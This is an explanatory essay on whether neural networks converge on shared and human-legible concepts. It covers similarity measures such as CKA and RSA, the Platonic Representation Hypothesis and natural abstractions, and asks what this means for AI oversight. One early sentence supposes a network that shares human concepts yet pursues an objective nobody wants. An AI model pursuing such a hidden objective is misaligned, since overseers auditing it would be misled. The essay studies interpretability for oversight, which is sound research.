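# Do neural networks converge on human concepts, and does oversight depend on it?

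## What representations and concepts are, and how two systems are compared

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well at some task, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Engineers write the training procedure but not what the network learns from it, and nobody can tell what it has learned just by looking at the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

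Separately trained networks often organise what they learn in similar ways, and partly in the way that brains do. Some researchers infer that capable AI will end up with the concepts people already have, and that people will therefore still be able to inspect it. This inference combines two questions: whether networks come to share human concepts, and whether people need them to in order to oversee AI. Oversight here means people's ability to find out what an AI system is doing and why, and to correct it. An audit is a narrower, bounded investigation of whether a model has a given fault, such as a hidden objective.

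*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that if all networks develop the same core concepts once they are large enough, then the trouble that unshared concepts cause for interpreters should shrink as networks grow. But shared concepts don't guarantee good behavior. A network could divide up the world exactly as people do and still pursue an objective that nobody wants, just as people can commit fraud using ordinary ideas. Overseers could also cope well with a network that uses distinctions no person has ever drawn, either by learning those distinctions or by catching the fault some other way.

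### Representations, directions and probes

A phone's photo app can use a neural network to find every picture of a dog when the owner types "dog". Each photograph enters the network as a long list of pixel values and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, applies a nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list at a given layer, which might hold a thousand numbers, is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. In their short history of the field, Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2014 visualised the inside of an early image network, AlexNet, and found that its first layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns.

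A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and most of the research examines the geometry of that space. If dog photographs lie towards one side of the space and cat photographs towards another, a photograph's position along a straight line between the two groups can be used to tell dog from cat. Researchers call this line a linear direction. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) use a standard statistical method to find the line along which two classes are furthest apart, then project each image onto it. If an image lands near the midpoint, the representation does not clearly place it in either class.

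A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a network's representations to predict labels supplied by people. If $h$ is the representation of a photograph, a linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and predicts "yes" when the result is above zero. To test whether the photo app's network represents that a picture was taken indoors, researchers could label a few thousand photographs as indoor or outdoor, fit $w$ and $b$ to most of them, and check the probe's predictions on the rest.

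Good guesses show that the information is there, but not that the app uses it to find dogs. Probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in networks, and Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence. A stronger test is to shift the representation along the direction and see whether the network's behaviour changes. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) describes methods that use directions both to predict a concept and to interfere with behaviour. A limit that matters more for this subject is that a probe finds only what somebody thought to label. Some methods start without labels, such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Someone then has to work out what the features mean.

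### Concepts, and which of them are legible

A concept is a reusable distinction that a person or a network uses to predict or to act. The owner of the phone has the concept of a dog, and the app's network has something that does a similar job. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept more loosely, as any property whose value is determined by some function of the machine, so "the machine refuses to answer" and "neuron 1383 fires" both qualify. By that definition, every network has endless concepts, most of them useless. Requiring concepts to be reusable narrows them to the ones worth asking about.

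Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. Their example from outside the overlap is move 37 of the second game that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that some general pattern behind it had never occurred to people. They are also wary of concepts that seem to fall inside the overlap. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was favourable or unfavourable. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give the unit's concept a new name, because it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out. This seems right as a default,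 since a probe or neuron that matches a human label in 90 percent of cases still differs from it in the other 10 percent, and an auditor may care most about those.

A concept is human-legible if people can name it, recognise it and use it correctly after reasonable study. The paper on agentic interpretability offers a test, which is to give a person new examples and measure how accurately they predict whether the concept applies. For an unfamiliar chess concept, the person would judge whether a new board position is an instance of it. A concept can therefore be legible without being familiar. For example, a beginner at chess doesn't know what a fork is, but can learn in an afternoon to recognise when one piece attacks two others at once.

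### Measuring agreement between two systems

Researchers can't compare two networks by matching their lists of numbers position by position, because the 12th number in one list has no counterpart in the other, and the lists may differ in length. Instead, they compare relations between inputs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define representational alignment as the similarity of two similarity structures. This means measuring how similar each system makes every pair of inputs, then comparing the two sets of results. *Representational geometry*, an account of the method from neuroscience, likewise explains that comparing tables of distances avoids having to match neurons in a brain with units in a model, which is difficult and generally takes a separate experiment.

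Three measures do most of the work in this literature. Suppose both systems process the same $n$ inputs.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks at each input's closest companions. Let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs that lie nearest to input $i$ in system A, and $N_B(i)$ the same for system B. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

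Huh and colleagues used $k=10$, with about a thousand inputs.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the overall pattern. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Put A's representations in a matrix $X$ with one row per input, do the same for B in $Y$, and subtract from each column its average. Linear CKA is then

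$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, came from neuroscience. It lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each system, $D_X$ and $D_Y$, and correlates the two lists, commonly by rank:

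$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(D_X,\,D_Y\big)$$

A small case shows how the three behave. Two networks process six photographs, and to keep the arithmetic short each network represents a photograph by a single number. Network A has spread the photographs from animals to vehicles. Network B has spread them roughly by size, which puts the horse among the vehicles and the bicycle beside the pets. With $k=2$:

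| Photograph | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −5 | −5 | dog, horse | dog, bicycle | 1/2 |
| Dog | −4 | −4 | cat, horse | cat, bicycle | 1/2 |
| Horse | −2 | 2 | dog, cat | car, bus | 0 |
| Bicycle | 2 | −2 | car, bus | dog, cat | 0 |
| Car | 4 | 4 | bus, bicycle | bus, horse | 1/2 |
| Bus | 5 | 5 | car, bicycle | car, horse | 1/2 |

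The shares add up to 2, and dividing by six photographs gives a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 0.33.

CKA requires the positions in each column to average zero, and these already do. With one number per photograph, CKA is the square of the sum of the products of the two networks' positions, divided by the product of each network's sum of squares. The products are 25, 16, −4, −4, 16 and 25, which add up to 74. The squares add up to 90 in each network, so CKA is $74^2/(90\times 90)$, or about 0.68.

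RSA compares 15 pairs. Seven are the same distance apart in both networks. The distance changes for the other eight, which each include either the horse or the bicycle but not both. For example, the cat and the horse are 3 apart in A and 7 apart in B. Correlating the ranks of the distances in the two networks gives 0.64.

### What counts as a high score

These scores mean little without a chance baseline, the score that two unrelated systems would get. To obtain one, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, keep A fixed and repeatedly reassign B's representations to the inputs at random, recomputing the score each time. They prove that the mutual nearest-neighbour score averages $k/(n-1)$ under chance. With six photographs and $k=2$, that is 2/5, or 0.40, so the two networks above, at 0.33, score slightly below chance. The chance averages in this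 example are 0.20 for CKA and zero for RSA, and the networks score well above both. These results are compatible because A and B have similar coarse layouts but differ in which photographs are nearest neighbours.

The average shuffled score is not quite enough as a baseline either, because shuffled scores vary. Of the 720 ways to pair the six positions in A with the six in B, 72 give a CKA of at least 0.68. A score that high would occur by chance one time in ten, so it is weak evidence, and six items are far too few for a real study. Gröger and colleagues therefore set the zero point at a high percentile of the shuffled scores and treat anything below it as no agreement. This precaution is all the more important because raw scores also rise with the width and depth of the networks.

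Shuffling controls for one kind of accidental agreement, but not for agreement that comes from similarity in the inputs themselves. Photographs of a car and a bus, for example, may both show a lot of grey road. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that such similarity can give a high CKA even between two random networks, which have learned nothing. It proposes estimating how much of each network's similarity pattern the raw inputs explain and removing that part before comparing the networks. Attributing agreement to learning therefore requires a baseline that accounts for input similarity as well as a shuffled one.

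### What the scores leave out

All three measures are designed to ignore some differences. For example, multiplying every position in B by −10 changes none of the three results. In a space of many dimensions, the equivalent is rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of points and scaling it evenly. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a good measure should ignore these changes, since the order in which a network stores its numbers is arbitrary. But they argue that some other reversible linear changes, such as stretching one direction and squashing another, should affect the result. A measure that ignores all reversible linear changes gives the same result for any two representations once there are at least as many neurons as inputs (assuming that the inputs' vectors are linearly independent), so it cannot separate good matches from bad ones.

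The measures differ in how they handle distance. If network A moved all three vehicles another 100 units away from the animals, the neighbour score would stay at 0.33, because no photograph's two nearest neighbours would change. RSA would stay at 0.64, because the rank order of the distances would not change, but CKA would fall to 0.38. The neighbour score also ignores the order of a photograph's neighbours, as Huh and colleagues note, so a, b and c count the same as c, a and b.

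Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA weights each direction by how much the representations vary along it, so the few directions with the most variation dominate the result. A distinction that a network makes rarely, or along a direction with little variation, hardly affects the score. Two models could therefore have a CKA close to 1 and still differ in the one respect that an audit is meant to detect.

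Similarity scores such as RSA and CKA were not designed to capture the computation behind a network's geometry, so two networks can score low when they compute the same thing or high when they compute different things. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks trained on known functions. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even had a lower RSA similarity to each other than either had to a network that computed only simple linear features. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues tested the opposite case on handwritten digits. They added a training objective that changed how a network organised its units internally. The RSA and CKA scores did not change by a statistically detectable amount, although the altered network differed in how well it handled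 unfamiliar inputs.

### Three claims that arguments run together

If models agree with each other, it doesn't follow that they agree with people, nor does agreement with people imply that people can understand what a model uses. Discussions of shared concepts tend to make both inferences.

Image recognition supplies the counterexample to the first. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked whether networks and people get the same pictures wrong. Some overlap is inevitable: two observers who are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of pictures by luck alone ($0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1$). The authors therefore subtract the expected overlap $c_{\text{exp}}$ from the observed overlap $c_{\text{obs}}$ and rescale:

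$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Sixteen standard image networks were tested on silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another. In all three experiments, the networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The $\kappa$ between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the pictures with swapped textures. Human labels in training do not explain the networks' agreement, since *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that networks trained without labels make errors on the same images as networks trained with them.

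Newer models have not closed the gap. *LAION-C* (2025), a test built from distorted images, puts $\kappa$ between current vision models and people at 0.15 to 0.45. Comparing these values with the maximum of 1 exaggerates the gap, because people do not agree perfectly with each other either. The 2020 study of self-supervised models measured an average $\kappa$ of 0.32 between one person and another. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) makes the fairer comparison with human agreement on the same pictures, and finds that almost all the models it tested matched people's errors less closely than people matched each other's.

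Qian and colleagues compared systems by their internal representations rather than by behaviour such as errors, using recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. For each pair of categories, they measured each image's position along the axis that separates the categories, then correlated these positions between two systems. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The 43 image networks correlated with the monkeys at 0.29 on average, but with one another about as strongly as the two monkeys did.

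The second step, from agreement to understanding, fails because two systems can have matching geometry while relying on different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, took images that other researchers had shown to macaques and added a small patch to each, whose position indicated the category. They put the patches in nearby positions for categories that the monkeys' visual cortex represented as similar. A network trained on these images relied entirely on the patch, and its accuracy dropped to about chance without it. Yet on images with the patch, its RSA score with the monkey cortex equalled that of networks trained on ordinary pictures. Someone who had only the score would have wrongly concluded that this network recognised objects much as a primate does.

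The patches were contrived, but the paper argues that ordinary image sets contain the same kind of confound, because dogs and cats are more like each other than like ships in shape, colour and texture. A system that attends only to texture can therefore match one that attends only to shape.

Even a genuine match with the brain would not settle the last claim, because people cannot interpret brains. A network that worked exactly like human visual cortex would be about as hard to explain as the cortex itself. Geirhos and colleagues mention the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped essentially all of its nervous system but do not fully understand how it produces the worm's behaviour.

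People can also come to understand a network's concepts that they don't already share. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study that extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that human players did not have, and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

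## The view that networks converge on the structure of the world

The most ambitious argument for shared concepts is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed at MIT. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different data and for different tasks converge on one shared statistical model of reality. Convergence means that representational alignment grows as networks become larger or more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall, with training data as the shadows. On this view, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about it record the same event, and a network that models either kind of data well enough ends up modelling the world that produced it. Phillip Isola, the senior author, explained the agreement between vision and language models in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On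 How They Encode Reality* (2026), saying "they're both shadows of the same world".

Other researchers had already suggested that all networks that perform well might represent the world in the same way. They called this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. Huh and colleagues add that the common representation reflects the world. This claim needs defending because two networks trained on the same photographs could agree just because both have picked up quirks of that collection. Agreement between networks trained on different collections is better evidence, and agreement between a network trained only on images and one trained only on text is better still, because images and text have few quirks in common. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, although the highest score was 0.16 out of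 a possible 1. Gröger and colleagues later found that only the agreement about close neighbours holds up well.

### Three pressures towards one solution

Why should separate training runs end in the same place? Huh and colleagues offer three reasons, each tied to a different part of training.

They call the first the multitask scaling hypothesis. Each task a network has to perform rules out some representations, so adding tasks can only narrow the options. A network that only separates dogs from cats could rely on fur texture. If it must also recognise breeds, tell whether the animal is running and judge how far away it is, it needs something closer to body parts, posture and depth. More data has the same effect, since each example is another constraint. Predicting the next word amounts to a great many tasks, because the right continuation may depend on arithmetic in one text and on geography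 in another.

This establishes that the list gets shorter, but not that it shrinks to one entry, or that the remaining entries resemble each other.

According to the capacity hypothesis, larger networks are more likely to converge on the same representation. Suppose that some representation is best for a given training objective. A small network may be unable to compute it, so two small networks will learn different approximations. Larger networks can compute more functions, so two of them are more likely to both be able to compute the best representation, even if their designs differ.

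Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two networks can perform almost perfectly and still have dissimilar representations. They study networks in which each possible answer has its own vector, and the answer whose vector best matches the representation of the input gets the highest probability. This family includes image classifiers and next-word predictors. One classifier might have its vectors for dog, wolf, bus and truck in that order round a circle, while a second has them in the order dog, bus, wolf, truck, with its representations of the photographs rearranged to match. As the answer vectors get longer, both classifiers put nearly all their probability on the right answer, and the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero. Yet wolves are next to dogs in one and opposite them in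 the other, and no linear transformation turns one layout into the other. Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar mechanism in real classifiers of small photographs. In their synthetic experiments, however, wider networks learned more similar representations. So the capacity hypothesis may well describe what training tends to do, but it does not follow from good performance.

The simplicity bias hypothesis is meant to fill this gap. A network with a billion weights could produce the same outputs as a small one in a needlessly complicated way. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend to find simple fits, and that this tendency gets stronger with size. Part of it may come from deliberate penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, but it also appears without them.

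A model simple enough to solve exactly complicates this account. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) analyses two networks whose trainable layers only multiply and add, trained on differently transformed versions of the same inputs. Almost all of the solutions with the lowest possible error are unaligned. But the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, takes small noisy steps, and the noise pushes training towards solutions where the gradients are small. Those solutions are perfectly aligned in every pair of layers. None of the three pressures explains this, because all the competing solutions compute the same function from input to output, and so are equally capable and equally simple. Weight decay breaks the perfect alignment in this model. Real networks are not linear, so the result doesn't refute the simplicity hypothesis, but it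 suggests that convergence could depend on details of the training method that have little to do with the world.

### Why images and text could give the same geometry

The three pressures are reasons to expect a common endpoint, but not to expect a particular one. To propose a specific endpoint, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world and derive the representation that a certain kind of network would learn in it. They present this representation as one of several candidates.

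The world is a sequence of separate events, $Z=[z_1,\dots,z_T]$. An observation turns each event into something a network can process, such as an image or a sentence. The important assumption is that observations are one-to-one, meaning each event has exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share an image or a sentence.

The network is a contrastive learner, which means that it learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Let $P_{\text{coor}}(a,b)$ be the probability that two observations from the same short window are $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be how often each occurs overall. If a fraction $p$ of the training pairs are genuine, the best possible guess has these log odds:

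$$\log\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{random}\mid a,b)}=\log\frac{P_{\text{coor}}(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $a$ and $b$, which is positive when they occur together more often than chance and negative when they do so less often. The second term is a constant. The network's guess is the inner product of its two vectors, $\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle$, so training pushes the inner products towards PMI plus a constant. A table of inner products for all pairs is called a kernel, and the network's kernel therefore shows which things tend to occur together.

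A small example shows what such a network would learn. Suppose that a harbour has four kinds of event: a wave breaks, a heron lands, a truck passes and a crane swings round. Out of 32 pairs of events that happen close together, the counts are:

| | Wave | Heron | Truck | Crane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Heron | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Crane | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

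Each event makes up 8 of the 32, or a quarter, so chance alone would put 2 in every cell. With logarithms to base 2, the PMI of an event with itself is $\log_2(4/2)=1$. The PMI of wave with heron, and of truck with crane, is $\log_2(2/2)=0$. All other pairs have a PMI of $\log_2(1/2)=-1$.

No set of vectors has exactly these inner products. The 16 PMI values add up to −4, whereas the inner products of any set of vectors add up to the squared length of their sum, which cannot be negative. Adding a constant of 0.25 to every entry solves the problem, and these vectors then fit the table (to rounding):

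| Event | Vector |
|---|---|
| Wave | (0.87, 0.71, 0) |
| Heron | (0.87, −0.71, 0) |
| Truck | (−0.87, 0, 0.71) |
| Crane | (−0.87, 0, −0.71) |

The first coordinate separates the waterside from the building site, although nothing in the data was labelled that way.

Under the one-to-one assumption, every wave has its own image and its own sentence. Wave images and heron images therefore occur together exactly as often as waves and herons do, and so do the corresponding sentences. A network trained on images and a network trained on sentences learn from the same co-occurrence counts, so they learn the same kernel. Their vectors may differ by a rotation, which leaves every inner product unchanged.

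The derivation is sound, but it covers fewer cases than it may seem to. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the world is smooth enough, a condition they admit is somewhat strict. With a million events, it would require almost all pairs of different events to be about equally related, leaving little structure in the kernel for networks to share. The condition is sufficient but not necessary (the harbour example fails it and still has an exact solution), so this is a gap in the proof rather than a counterexample. A bigger limitation is that most language models are not contrastive learners. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows that next-word prediction determines a network's representation at best up to a reversible linear transformation, which can stretch the space and change which items are neighbours.

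Still, evidence from language supports the central idea that co-occurrence shapes geometry. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) models words associated with a time of year, such as "snow" or "harvest". If each word is more likely to appear near its own season, then how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart their seasons are. The text then contains enough information to recover the layout of the calendar, even if no sentence describes it.

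### The colour study

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours, building on an earlier finding that distances between colour words in language models resemble the distances people perceive between the colours.

For images, they sampled 300,000 pixel colours that occurred within four pixels of each other in a standard set of small photographs. They computed the PMI of each pair of colours from how often the two occurred together, and treated a high PMI as a short distance. For language, they put each of 20 colour words into three plain sentences, such as "This color is red", and measured the distances between the words' representations in two language models, one trained contrastively and the other trained to fill in missing words. They then used a standard procedure to find the three-dimensional layout that best fitted each set of distances. They rotated, shifted and scaled each layout,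 flipping it where necessary, to match CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different to people.

All three layouts roughly matched CIELAB. This illustrates the mechanism well, because neither the pixel counts nor the text contained human judgements of how similar two colours look. It is weaker evidence for the general hypothesis. A match is fairly easy to get with twenty words in three dimensions after the best rotation and scaling, and the layouts were compared only by plotting them side by side. Colour is also an unusually favourable case, since neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface and so have similar colours. It would be harder to recover the layout of legal or moral terms from pixel counts.

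### When observations lose information

Real captions do not correspond one-to-one with events. Suppose the person writing the harbour's sentences doesn't know birds and calls the heron a crane. The text now has three words, and "crane" accounts for half of all observations. "Crane" occurs 3 times with "wave" and 3 times with "truck", where chance predicts 4 for each pair, so both pairs have a PMI of −0.42. In the images, the heron is associated with the waves and the crane with the trucks, but the text has a single word for both, exactly midway between "wave" and "truck". A larger language model trained for longer would only fit this distorted table more precisely.

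Longer sentences help, because "a crane wades through the shallows" makes clear that the crane is a bird. Huh and colleagues tested this by having a language model summarise detailed image descriptions at various lengths. The longer the caption, the better its representation matched that of the image. For the realistic case, they suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which alignment rises only up to a cap set by the information the two kinds of data share and by the capacity of each model. They add that the cap may not matter much in practice, since CLIP, a model trained to keep only what images and their captions share, does well on many purely visual tasks.

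Balestriero and LeCun try to make the realistic case precise. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which learn by giving similar vectors to two views of related things. Their main theorem is that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation if each observation determines the state of the world, the training pairs link the same states in each kind of data, and the best solution is unique apart from rotation. They also allow for details that belong to only one kind of data, such as the wording of a caption or the angle of a camera, and prove that any part of a network's representation used for these details is unavailable for alignment.

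They measured this loss using photographs with five captions each. On a scale where 1 means the scene alone determines the representation, a network trained to match different captions of the same photograph scored 0.80. A next-word predictor trained on the same captions scored 0.61, so it kept more of each caption's wording.

Li (2026) replied within weeks in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*. Li considers training pairs that show exactly the same state twice, as two photographs of one scene would in the idealised model. Training then requires only that the two views get the same vector, and does not constrain how the vectors for different scenes relate. With 60 states and 8 dimensions, two networks can both meet this requirement perfectly and have nothing in common. Li also points out that captions describe only part of an image, as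 Balestriero and LeCun themselves note, so the theorem does not apply to the experiments meant to support it.

Li's correction seems right, but the theorem still holds when pairs link different but related states, as in the harbour table, where all of the useful structure came from how often different events occurred together. The argument for convergence therefore requires separate networks to be exposed to the same relations between things, which is a stronger requirement than getting their data from the same world.

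### What the authors concede

Some information has no counterpart in another medium. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how an image could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions used in their test contained very similar information by design, but that most data is hard to translate from one medium to another. He noted that people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

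The hypothesis also applies only to systems that do many things well. A program that predicts the structure of proteins and one that keeps a car in its lane may share very little, and Huh and colleagues accept that a specialised system may do better with shortcuts detached from reality. Even among general systems, they see less convergence outside vision and language. Robotics, for example, has no standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because slow, expensive hardware limits how much data researchers can collect.

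Their concession about researchers matters most for oversight. People who build AI often want it to reason and perform as humans do, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips. Networks could therefore become more alike and more human-like even if quite different kinds of intelligence are possible. The trend would then reflect the habits of one research community and could stop if those habits changed.

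### From a model of reality to human concepts

Even if the hypothesis is entirely true, the conclusion that capable AI will use human concepts requires several more premises.

One is that people are close to the endpoint themselves. Huh and colleagues give some reason to think so, because brains and networks both have to extract structure from sights and sounds, and comparisons have found substantial similarities between them. But the capacity hypothesis also applies to brains, which have a limited size, one lifetime of experience and a set of tasks that evolution favoured. If small networks differ from large ones because they cannot reach the best representation, people may fall short of it too. A growing network could then become more like people at first and less like them later, as it moved towards an optimum that human brains never reach.

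The argument also assumes that a shared geometry comes with shared concepts, but the same geometry allows many different concepts. A kernel records how similar things are, not which distinctions to draw between them. The four harbour vectors, for example, can be divided into waterside and building site, or into moving water and everything else. Rotating the vectors also leaves the kernel unchanged but mixes their coordinates, so the coordinate that separated the waterside from the building site no longer does so on its own. Li observes that working out what individual components mean takes additional information, which training does not supply.

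Similarity scores also don't settle what a representation is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that some internal state occurs whenever a dog is present, and also when a horse appears in bad light. The state might represent dogs and misrepresent the horse, or it might correctly represent "dog or badly lit horse". The pattern of occurrences is the same either way, and similarity scores are computed from such patterns, so two networks could agree perfectly without anyone knowing which of the two contents they share. Landau and Keren suggest looking at the state's function, meaning what the rest of the network does with it and how that contributes to success or failure. An auditor whose monitor relies on a "dog" signal needs to know whether badly lit horses also trigger it.

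Finally, people would have to be able to recognise and use the concepts. An accurate statistical model of reality would include many regularities that nobody has noticed. A network would contain more of these regularities as it approached such a model, so the hypothesis could be entirely correct even if the share of the network's concepts that people can understand fell.

### Shared structure without Plato

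Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that Huh and colleagues conflate five claims: that representations have a common structure, that this structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They defend the first claim for representations of text, images, sound and brain activity, and argue against the last. They leave the other three open, though they agree that there is considerable evidence that the common structure is growing.

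Their most memorable objection is about dragons. The word for "dragon" lies close to the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Dragons do not exist, so this shared structure cannot reflect them. Other words describe how things affect us. If someone warms one hand, cools the other and puts both into the same lukewarm water, it will feel cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one, so "hot" and "cold" do not simply name properties of the water. Even words that pick out something real, as moral terms do on some theories, may not pick out anything fundamental.

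These objections succeed against the claim about fundamental reality, but the derivation doesn't depend on that claim. Huh and colleagues allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning, so pictures of dragons and stories about dragons are events like any others. Landau and Keren likewise distinguish the metaphysical reading from a modest one, on which networks converge on the statistics of whatever produced their data. Examples such as dragons don't refute the modest reading. But Huh and colleagues invited the metaphysical reading by writing of "the actual world outside the cave" and by comparing their view to the idea that science converges on the truth.

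Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation is that people experience certain things together and then produce texts and pictures in which those things also occur together. A description of a hike will mention mountains, trails and camping, and a photograph of it will show them together. Networks trained on either texts or pictures learn these associations. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also avoids a Platonic explanation, but attributes the agreement to overlapping demands of the models' tasks.

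On this account, the data record the world as humans experience it. Ordinary cameras capture only the light that human eyes can see, usually from about eye level, and audio formats are designed for human hearing. The colour study fits this explanation at least as well as the Platonic one, because its photographs, vocabulary and standard of comparison all depend on human colour vision.

If networks learn the structure of human experience, their concepts should be fairly close to ours, whereas those in a perfect model of reality might not be. This is in one way encouraging for people who hope to inspect AI systems, but the benefit would last only as long as the data came from people. Ramidi and Scharp doubt that the representations of an alien intelligence with different senses would match ours, and the same doubt applies to a network trained mainly on instrument readings or on games against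 itself. To test how far the agreement reaches, they propose building simulated worlds whose hidden structure is known and comparing networks trained on human data with the brains and behaviour of other primates.

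## The view that natural concepts can be translated between different minds

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which distinctions minds draw between things, and two networks can differ on this even if they agree on how similar the things are. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed the hypothesis since about 2020, and in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) he divides it into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information about the system that matters far away from it fits into a summary much shorter than a full description of the system. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.

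A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only its angle of rotation. Wentworth uses chaos to explain why so little information matters at a distance. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, small uncertainties about their positions soon grow until nobody can predict where any ball will be. The number of balls, the volume of the box and the total energy don't change, so an outsider can still use them to make predictions.

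This also suggests why different minds might settle on the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a summary and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse can't predict any effect of each hair's movement, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal to it, and would matter to almost anything else nearby. A mind with unlimited computing power could simulate every hair and do without the concept of a cat, but real minds have limited computing power and so need summaries.

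The hypothesis allows for minds that don't use every natural abstraction. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but would learn it from a few examples. Chan and colleagues state two further claims that must hold if the hypothesis is to help people understand AI. Natural abstractions must be roughly discrete, so that one doesn't blend into the next, and any general intelligence must be able to learn all of them except those too complex for it to hold.

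### Natural latents

This is hard to prove because two models can make identical predictions with different internal structures, as the two classifiers of Nielsen and colleagues nearly do. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when translation between such models is still guaranteed.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. These could be two well-separated pockets of gas in the same container. Each agent explains the observations using latents, which are variables in a model that the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent is $\Lambda_A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda_B$. The agents give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in $X_1$ and $X_2$, and they agree on where one part ends and the other begins. Their latents can be completely different, except that each must satisfy a condition called mediation:

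$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

Once an agent knows the latent, observing one part gives no further information about the other, so the latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common.

A natural latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part is enough to work out its value:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

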